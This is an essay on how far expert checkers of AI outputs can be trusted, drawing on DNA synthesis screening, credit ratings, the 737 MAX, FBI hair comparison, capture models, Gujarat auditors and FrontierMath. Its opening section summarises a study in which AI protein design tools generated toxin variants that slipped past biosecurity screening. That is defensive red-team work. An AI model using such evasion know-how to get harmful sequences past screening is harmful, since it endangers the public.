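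In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well screening tools detect AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The project, led from Microsoft, began in late 2023 as a case study for a workshop. The team used open-source AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including the poison ricin, and ran them through four companies' screening tools. Detection was unreliable, and one tool missed more than three quarters of the variants. The team worked confidentially with the companies and biosecurity bodies for ten months on software updates, and published in *Science* only once these were in wide use. On average, the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function.

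The team did the study entirely on computers because making the proteins would have been dangerous and in some cases probably illegal. They therefore relied again on a structure predictor, this time to identify the designs most likely to be harmful. If its predictions were wrong, the 97 per cent figure could overstate or understate the share of dangerous variants that the tools catch. The team also did not test proteins with no known dangerous relative. In a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist described predicting the hazards of such proteins as a significant challenge for the future.

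Detection rates are also hard to interpret without false-alarm rates, since a tool that flagged every order would catch every dangerous one. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and a tool catches 97 per cent of dangerous orders but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag roughly 1,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one. Customer checks are then needed to tell them apart, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for that work. The checks cost little compared with the DNA, but companies that skip them still save money.

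Screening tools do not all agree on which sequences are dangerous. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, gave several tools the same test sequences and found that disagreements usually came from a single tool. Some arose because developers defined "sequence of concern" differently, and better software cannot resolve those. Eight of the twelve names on the Wittmann paper also appear on this one. The overlap is unsurprising because the field is small and developers have to take part in tests of their own tools, but a regulator who treats the two papers as independent confirmation will overestimate the evidence.

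### Secrecy and the supply of checkers

Publishing everything would let more people check the work, but it could also help someone evade screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the team consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations. Some wanted full transparency so that people could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

The team settled on *managed access*, which releases sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. A non-profit organisation called IBBIS holds the data and code in tiers, sorted by hazard. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Material can be declassified when the risk subsides. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently,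 and the leadership of *Science* accepted this approach.

The argument for managed access is that nobody can recall a published method. The team compares its approach to computer security, where researchers keep a newly discovered flaw confidential until a fix is available. The comparison suits companies that installed the updates, but ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, and updating screening software has no effect on those. This strengthens the argument for keeping hazardous details restricted after the updates are out. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, extends the idea to design software, with stricter access for riskier tools and a requirement that access remain fair for legitimate users.

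Supporters of openness reply that restrictions also slow down people who are trying to help. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about a related proposal to restrict the most hazardous pathogen data. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine developers began work within days. Waiting for a committee that met once a month would have caused a harmful delay. This is a strong argument for exempting emergencies, but a weaker one against restricting a detailed record of what screening software missed, because few vaccine developers will ever need that record.

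Restrictions also make it harder to find the specialists' mistakes. A mathematician who doubts a Lean proof can download it and run a checker, but someone who doubts the 97 per cent figure must ask a committee drawn from the same small field for access. If she finds evidence that the figure is wrong, the access agreement may prevent her from publishing it. Managed access is still much better than total secrecy in this respect, since it admits at least some outsiders. IBBIS could make managed access easier to judge by publishing how many applications it receives, how many it refuses and why, none of which would help an attacker.

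Secrecy about which companies screen has a stronger justification. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that screening by roughly 80 per cent of providers would meaningfully reduce the risk, if attackers cannot tell which ones screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set the same aim for the funder Sentinel Bio and call it "strategic ambiguity". They also want 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The public could see the overall result of these tests but not individual providers' results, so public embarrassment would not push a careless company to improve. A regulator with access to the individual results would have to apply that pressure instead.

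### Screening rules in 2026

The United States moved some way towards that on 5 November 2026, when the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the old system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify screening tools. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

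According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will also test the tools and suppliers itself by trying to get sequences past them. This is probably the best available answer to the problem of secrecy, because an official tester can keep the test sequences confidential and still report whether a supplier passed. The policy covers benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory. An institution can lose its federal research funding for up to five years for violations.

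The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only recipients of federal life sciences funding. They must buy from suppliers on a public approved list, which partly conflicts with strategic ambiguity about which companies screen orders, although a company missing from the list may still screen. NIST's role also depends on available funding, and a future administration could revise the policy.

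Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would require every company selling to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. The rule may be a good one, but manufacturers that already screen also have a commercial reason to support it, because it would bind their cheaper competitors.

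Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects American requirements to spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That would extend screening faster than a treaty could, but it would leave much of the world relying on NIST's list of dangerous sequences and on the few people able to identify what is missing from it.

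## Experts who vouched for ratings, aircraft and forensic evidence

Countries that come to rely on NIST's list of dangerous sequences will depend on experts they did not choose and cannot easily check. Investors, airline passengers and jurors have depended on such experts before. Until 2007, investors bought mortgage securities largely because rating agencies had given them high ratings. Passengers boarded the Boeing 737 MAX because regulators had certified it, and jurors convicted people partly because FBI examiners told them that two hairs matched.

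| | Mortgage securities | Boeing 737 MAX | Hair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the result | Investment banks | Boeing | An FBI examiner |
| Who interpreted it | Credit rating agencies | The US aviation regulator, partly through Boeing's employees | The same examiner, in court |
| Who paid the interpreter | The banks | The government and Boeing | The government |
| What the public relied on | A grade such as AAA | A certificate | Testimony |

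### Credit ratings of mortgage securities

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called *tranches*. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche loses money first, and the top tranche loses only after the others have nothing left. Banks also pooled lower tranches bought from many such securities and divided the pool into new tranches, creating a type of *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO). Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch used statistical models to grade the tranches. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) note in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that 70 to 85 per cent of a typical deal received the top grade, AAA.

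Whether a tranche deserved that grade depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds ten mortgage tranches, each with a one in ten chance of failing, and its own top tranche loses money only if at least five of them fail. The chance of that is about one in 600 if the ten fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail together. The same arithmetic applies to referees who learned from one faulty textbook. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70 per cent of the assets were securities backed by home loans, and about 75 per cent dated from 2005 and 2006, so a single fall in house prices could damage most of them at once.

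Few investors tried to work this out for themselves. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, explains that a rating let them compare a CDO with an ordinary company bond just by comparing the interest each paid at the same grade. In a survey MacKenzie cites, 74 per cent of US fund managers had to observe a minimum rating when buying, and regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies.

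The ratings failed publicly when homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and S&P had published warnings about the mortgage market but kept awarding high grades until they abruptly reversed course in July 2007. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been AAA. CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities accounted for about $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial institutions had written off by February 2009.

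Banks paid the agencies to grade the banks' own securities. The three agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like these. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an internal S&P email from March 2005, whose writer complained that a newer model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the numbers for risky mortgages "to preserve market share".

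A bank could also ask several agencies for a grade and use only the most generous, a practice called *rating shopping*. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of it in about 28,000 tranches and found that those with only one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than similar tranches with three. But only about 6 per cent of tranches had a single rating, so this kind of shopping explains little of the collapse. Where S&P and Moody's had both graded a tranche, they gave it the same grade 70 per cent of the time.

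Investors paid more for securities with two ratings, presumably because they took agreement as confirmation. *Rating Shopping or Catering* found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. An agency would raise a grade above its own model's output when its competitor had more lenient assumptions, so the second opinion was partly a response to the first, as with Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the agency's model implied. The model's output was more accurate here than the adjusted grades, although the Commission complained that agencies and banks had too often let models replace judgement.

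Payment does not fully explain the agencies' ratings, though. MacKenzie, who drew on 87 interviews, found that each agency had one group rating mortgage securities and another rating CDOs. When banks began making CDOs out of mortgage securities, the CDO group accepted the mortgage group's grades and put them into a model designed for company debt, keeping similar assumptions about how often borrowers default together. Hardly anyone understood both the state of the mortgage market and how much depended on those assumptions. MacKenzie found "no clear evidence" that the agencies saw the danger and ignored it to earn fees.

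Traders who stood to lose money made the same mistake. In 2006 a group at Morgan Stanley bet, correctly, that risky mortgage tranches would fail. To cover the cost of the bet, it insured about $16 billion of AAA CDO tranches against default, although those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of risky tranche. The trade lost $9 billion. These traders had no reason to want an inflated rating, so their loss is good evidence of a shared assumption. Some investors did have a reason to want one. An employee of one agency told MacKenzie of warning investors that a product another agency had rated AAA deserved only BBB, several grades lower. The investors agreed but still welcomed the AAA because it let them hold less capital.

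The rating errors were worse for some securities than for others. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed ordinary mortgage securities until the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent on average. That is far more than an AAA security should lose, but much less than the usual account of the crisis suggests. They left out CDOs, where they accept that losses were large. The ratings were therefore least reliable for CDOs, where one group of experts had built on another group's grades, as MacKenzie's explanation predicts.

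The investment firm PIMCO saw the problem and stopped managing new CDOs before the crisis, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*. One of its directors told a conference that the rating agencies were applying their methods to new kinds of loan with little or no repayment history. A model that fits past data well can still be untested on such loans.

Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the crisis, did little to change the system in which issuers pay for their own ratings. Senator Al Franken had proposed that a public body assign agencies to deals, and the Senate subcommittee suggested that the securities regulator rank agencies by accuracy. Regulators did more to reduce reliance on ratings. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that in June 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, replaced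 references to ratings in its rules with other standards and told banks to do their own analysis. This is sensible for a large bank, but a small one may have relied on ratings because it could not do the analysis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

No aviation regulator employs enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

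The 737 MAX was the twelfth version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor on the outside of the aircraft indicated too steep an angle. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could set it off.

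Boeing first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn knew about the earlier version, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator test and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about that test, but the FAA did not.

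The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that 189 people died on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. On both flights, a wrong sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS. Most pilots did not learn that the system existed until after the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and it did not carry passengers again for some 20 months.

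Investigators agreed about much of what had gone wrong. Democrats on the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans called their report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But in January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An outsider who checked only whether the process had been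 followed would therefore have missed the problem.

Conflict of interest and missing information are hard to separate here. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had reason to keep bad news from it, and auditors recorded concerns about undue pressure on these employees. But some who kept quiet may not have been protecting Boeing. FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old design, so an engineer could honestly think that a change to MCAS was someone else's responsibility. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. Everyone knew about MCAS by then, so missing information can't explain Boeing's conduct.

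In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. The law kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not do without it. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still short of engineers. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, but the Office of Inspector General was not sure that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem. A later audit found weaknesses in how the FAA supervised Boeing's factories, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*.

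### Microscopic hair comparison

For decades FBI examiners used microscopes to compare the colour, thickness and pigment of hairs from crime scenes with those of hairs from suspects. This comparison can rule a person out. If the hairs look alike, the suspect could have left the hair, but so could other people, and nobody knew how many because nobody had collected data on how common each type of hair was. If one person in a hundred had similar hair, a city of 500,000 would contain about 5,000 possible sources.

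Jurors heard much stronger claims. Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes examiners who stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, and others who gave a probability without data to support it. Examiners also cited the thousands of hairs they had compared in their careers, but in most cases nobody had ever told them whether they were right.

Errors in hair comparison began to come to light when laboratories learned to extract DNA from hair. According to IFLScience, the FBI's review followed the exoneration of three men, each convicted with the help of a different examiner. One of them, Santae Tribble, spent decades in prison for a murder in Washington after an examiner matched him to a hair in a stocking mask. DNA tests in 2012 showed that none of the 13 hairs from the mask was his and that one came from a dog.

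The FBI and the Justice Department then worked with two defence organisations to review nearly 3,000 old cases. Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* gives the results up to April 2015. Examiners' testimony had helped the prosecution in 268 trials, and it contained erroneous statements in 257 of them (96 per cent). Thirty-five of the defendants had received death sentences, 33 of them after flawed testimony, and nine had already been executed. According to NACDL (2015), the criminal defence lawyers' association, 26 of the 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports.

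The 96 per cent is the share of transcripts in which an examiner overstated the evidence, though people often misread it as the share of matches that were wrong. Many of the hairs in those cases may well have come from the defendant. In 2002 two FBI scientists, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, published a comparison of examiners' matches with DNA tests on the same hairs. Examiners had linked 80 hairs to a particular person, and DNA showed that nine of the links (11 per cent) were false. That share depends on how often the police already had the right suspect, so it would differ in other cases. Still, a juror who knew it could have treated a match as useful but fallible evidence.

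The government paid examiners the same salary whatever they concluded, so money was not the main cause. But they worked for the side that wanted a match, and often knew what investigators hoped for. A second opinion would not always have helped, because the second analyst might have learned the same methods from the FBI. Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015) reports that FBI examiners had taught these methods to between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts.

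The FBI had made DNA testing of hair routine by 2000, and the Justice Department later issued rules on what its examiners may tell a jury. In 2015 the FBI still considered microscopic hair comparison valid, though it used the method together with DNA testing.

### DNA profiling

DNA evidence was also disputed at first. In a New York murder case in 1989, experts for the prosecution and the defence met without the lawyers and jointly declared that the laboratory's results were not good enough to use. Geneticists then argued for several years about how rare a given profile is, because people with the same ancestry share many variants. The National Research Council published reports on the question in 1992 and 1996. Under a 1994 law, the FBI set laboratory standards, which now include regular proficiency tests for analysts.

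These disputes were productive because scientists could measure what they disagreed about. They could count how often each genetic variant occurs in a population, which nobody had done for the features of hairs. They could also test a laboratory's accuracy by sending it samples of known origin.

They learned to separate the chance that two people share a profile from the chance that a laboratory makes a mistake. Suppose a coincidental match has a probability of one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one case in a thousand because somebody swapped two samples. An innocent suspect then has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing to match. A juror who hears only "one in a billion" will be badly misled, even though the figure is correct.

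DNA analysts still make mistakes, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. In 2013 NIST sent the same mock cases to 108 laboratories. In one case, 74 of them implicated a person whose DNA was not in the mixture. The result embarrassed the laboratories, but it showed how they performed. Nobody ran a comparable test of the FBI's hair examiners while their testimony was helping to convict people.

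### Which causes carry over to AI outputs

Conflicts of interest, missing information and untested reliability all contributed to these failures, in different proportions. These problems also threaten some AI outputs much more than others.

| Cause | Clearest example | AI outputs most at risk | Where the risk is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Banks paid for their own ratings | Proofs and code that only a few paid reviewers have read | Formal proofs that outsiders can recheck |
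| Missing information | The FAA did not know how MCAS had changed | Software that changes after approval; hazardous protein designs | The correctness of a complete published proof |
| Untested reliability | Nobody had measured how often hair matches were wrong | Referees' approvals; predicted protein binding | Binding in a laboratory test with known controls |

A mathematician whom an AI company pays to read a proof has a conflict of interest like a rating agency's, although the fee is probably smaller and the mathematician's reputation matters more. If the proof is written in Lean, a biased checker can do little harm, because outsiders can rerun the check and the Lean kernel tests exactly what people want to know, whether the proof is valid. Rerunning the rating agencies' calculations would not have protected investors, because the same loans and assumptions in the same model would have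 produced AAA again.

Programs that predict protein structure are more like the rating models, since a second run repeats any mistake in the first. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that banks designed many of their securities to obtain high ratings, which made the models' errors more damaging. Companies that filter protein designs with a predictor run the same risk, but a laboratory can test the designs within weeks, whereas investors had to wait for house prices to fall to see the errors.

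People checking a formal proof don't lack information as the FAA did about MCAS, because the files contain everything they need. AI-written software is closer to the Boeing case, because an agent can widen what a program is allowed to do after a reviewer has approved an earlier version. The agent's developer may also have seen it fail in internal tests that customers don't hear about. It would help to require producers to report changes to safety-critical functions, as Congress did for aircraft manufacturers.

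Untested reliability is the most widespread of the three problems for AI outputs. Hardly anybody has measured how often specialists approve wrong AI-written proofs, so a referee's long experience may be no better a guide than a hair examiner's. Formal proofs have a milder version of the problem, similar to the confusion between the two probabilities in DNA evidence. Like "one in a billion", "verified in Lean" can mislead a listener who thinks it also rules out a formal statement that misrepresents the original theorem, which is much more likely than an invalid proof.

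Crashes and defaults can expose errors in aircraft certification and credit ratings, but a false theorem may have no visible effect for years. Errors in refereed proofs can therefore stay hidden, as errors in forensic hair comparisons did until DNA testing arrived. Mathematicians now have a second way to check proofs, which is to formalise them. They could formalise a random sample of papers that referees have approved, both human and AI-written, and count the results that nobody can repair. AI systems have made this affordable, and it would show for the first time how far a referee's approval can be trusted. The sample would have to be random to avoid the limitation of the FBI's review of hair comparisons, which covered only testimony that had helped the prosecution and so could not show how often examiners were right.

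## How intermediaries are captured and what protects their independence

Formalising a random sample of refereed papers would show how often referees approve false results, but not whether they made honest mistakes or had a reason to ignore the errors. An intermediary is *captured* when its judgement comes to serve the party it checks. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and benefit from it. In the 1930s, for example, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries competed more directly with railways. He argued that such a rule is worth a great deal to a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, so only the companies follow the issue. This explanation fits AI outputs that only specialists can check even better,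 because most people could not tell that anything was wrong even if they looked.

### Payment, access, careers and outlook

The most obvious kind of capture is by payment. An intermediary goes easy on a producer to keep the fees, grants or salary it depends on, as the rating agencies did with some of the banks that paid them.

Capture by access relies on things only the producer can give, such as early use of an unreleased AI model or a first look at a famous result. Scientific American reports that in May 2026 OpenAI privately contacted Litt, Sawin, Gowers and other mathematicians to verify its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Such an invitation may be worth more to a mathematician than a fee, and the company can invite someone else next time.

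Intermediaries can be captured through their careers, when they hope to work for the producer one day. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann report signs of this among American patent examiners, specialists who judge technical claims on the public's behalf. They found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. AI companies now employ many mathematicians, and a doctoral student who reads proofs for one of these companies may reasonably hope for a job there.

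Capture by shared outlook involves no reward. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that American financial regulators came to see the world much as bankers did without being bribed. According to Kwak, people tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, consider cleverer or more successful, or know socially. A mathematician who uses an AI company's models every day, and whose former students work there, might give the models' proofs the benefit of the doubt and sincerely deny any bias. Disclosure rules seldom help here, because there is no payment to disclose.

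These ties expose an intermediary to capture, but they are not evidence that it has happened. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's essay, complain that people allege capture much more often than they demonstrate it. They want accusers to show that decisions moved away from the public interest and that the industry caused this. The patent study partly meets that standard, since it compares how examiners treated different firms. No similar evidence exists for the mathematicians whom OpenAI approached in May. They wrote their companion paper without the company's direct involvement, and Wood criticised OpenAI's own paper for missing references.

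### What an honest report has to be worth

Economists can calculate what it costs to capture an intermediary by payment. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole models an organisation in which a principal hires a supervisor to report on an agent, who here corresponds to the producer of an AI output. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the agent wants hidden. The supervisor can conceal this evidence but cannot invent it, because anyone who sees real evidence can recognise it. An error in a proof is roughly like this, since it may take weeks to find but another specialist can often confirm it in an afternoon.

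If the producer gains *D* when the evidence stays hidden, it would spend up to *D* to keep the supervisor quiet. Side payments usually lose some of their value, since secret cash is risky and a favour may be worth less to the supervisor than the producer spent on it. Tirole's original model has no such losses, but later versions include them. If a fraction *k* of the value survives, the producer's best offer is worth *kD* to the supervisor, so the principal must make an honest report worth at least *kD* more to the supervisor than silence.

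For example, suppose a developer would gain $500,000 in publicity if a specialist kept quiet about a flaw in its new proof, and a fifth of the value of any side payment reaches her. She then needs a reward of at least 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 for reporting the flaw. A flat fee of any size does not count towards this amount, because she receives it whatever she reports. Concern for her reputation may reduce the reward she needs. If she would certainly lose a reputation worth $100,000 by keeping quiet, she needs no reward. But if the flaw has only a one in ten chance of coming out later, her reputation would have to be worth $1 million for her to need no reward.

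Economists normally assume that *k* is at most 1, which makes sense for cash. Access to an AI model may be an exception. Letting a mathematician use an unreleased model might cost a company $5,000 in computing and save the mathematician a year of work. In that case *k* is well above 1, and the principal would have to offer more than the company stands to gain. So a rule against paying reviewers may not prevent the cheapest way of influencing them.

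A second reviewer can greatly reduce the reward the principal must offer. Suppose the developer cannot influence the second reviewer, who finds the flaw with probability *r* even if the first keeps quiet. Silencing the first reviewer then hides the flaw only with probability 1 − *r*, so the developer gains (1 − *r*)*D* from it on average, and the reward needed falls to *k*(1 − *r*)*D*.

| Reviewers | Chance that the second finds the flaw | Developer's average gain from silencing the first | Reward the first needs |
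|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Two, the second independent | 80% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Two, the second guided by the first one's report | 5% | $475,000 | $95,000 |

A second reviewer who relies on the first reviewer's report mostly checks the steps it flags, and a bribed first reviewer will not have flagged the flaw. A second reviewer who works this way saves the principal only $5,000 on the reward, while an independent one saves $80,000. The principal pays for every second reading but pays the reward only when there is a flaw to report. If one proof in four has such a flaw and the first reviewer always finds it, an independent second reading is worth up to $20,000 per proof and a dependent one only $1,250.

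The developer might also try to influence the second reviewer. If the two reviewers have nothing in common, it has to win them over separately. But if they belong to the same department, and the developer has given the whole department free use of its model, that one favour may be enough to win over both.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor knows the truth and chooses whether to report it. But a reviewer who shares the producer's outlook may never notice the flaw, so a larger reward for reporting it would help little. Rewards also work badly when the evidence is a matter of opinion. A reviewer who earned $100,000 for finding that a theorem was unimportant would be tempted to reach that conclusion regardless of the theorem's merit.

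### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on captured intermediaries involved environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

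For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants kept the old system. The researchers measured pollution themselves at plants in both groups to learn the true levels.

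Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

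Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the central pool paid them. They knew how to measure pollution accurately, so poor training cannot explain the false readings. This is much stronger evidence of capture than a list of who paid whom. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, though, because the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together. Adopting only the cheapest of the three might not produce the same improvement.

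In a similar system for AI outputs, AI companies would pay into a fund run by, say, a mathematical society. The fund would draw reviewers at random from those qualified, pay them the same amount whatever they concluded and have some of their reports rechecked. Gujarat's inspectors could repeat a measurement with an instrument. The nearest equivalents for proofs are formalising a sample of the approved papers and planting known errors in papers sent out for review. Rechecks also reduce the need for rewards. If the fund rechecks one report in five, a reviewer tempted by a favour worth $100,000 will be honest if she stands to lose at least $500,000 when caught.

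The scheme suits software better than obscure number theory. A draw among 500 security reviewers is hard to influence in advance, but a company can stay on friendly terms with all five people who understand a certain kind of proof. Gujarat's plants also had to submit audits, and the regulator could punish them, whereas nobody can stop an AI company from posting a proof online. A company might still join voluntarily, because an endorsement from reviewers it didn't choose would be more convincing.

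### Who paid for FrontierMath

People can take an intermediary's funding into account only if they know about it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems for measuring what AI models can do. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Epoch kept most of them secret so that AI systems could not learn the answers in advance. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email.

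On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. In January 2025 critics pointed out online that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's support. Some had assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still completing. For those, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

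Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch had told some of them, without naming the company. It accepted that it should have told contributors systematically, began contacting them individually, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

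The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that a non-disclosure agreement was the reason for the silence. It quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems. OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the benchmark, but only verbally, and outsiders had no way to check. The released version of o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI may have used more computing for its own test, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated.

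The affair is good evidence that OpenAI influenced what Epoch told the public about its funding. There is no evidence that Epoch made the problems easier for OpenAI's models or misreported anyone's score. Contributors still had a legitimate complaint, because they could not decide whether to work for OpenAI without knowing that they were doing so. Epoch's promise of earlier disclosure addresses that complaint but does not change who owns the problems. The 50 withheld solutions better protect people who rely on the scores, because a test on those problems does not depend on OpenAI keeping a promise.

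### The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence

Soon after the Fields medallists' declaration of September 2026, OpenAI had results on more than a hundred open problems but little credibility among mathematicians. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), they declined and formed their own group. Melanie Matchett Wood told the newspaper that they wanted no special relationship with OpenAI and would advise any company.

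AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Terence Tao published on his blog on 21 September, uses milder wording, saying that the mathematicians formed the independent group "in agreement with OpenAI". The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Wood. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. AGMAI says on its website that members accept no payment for the work, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions.

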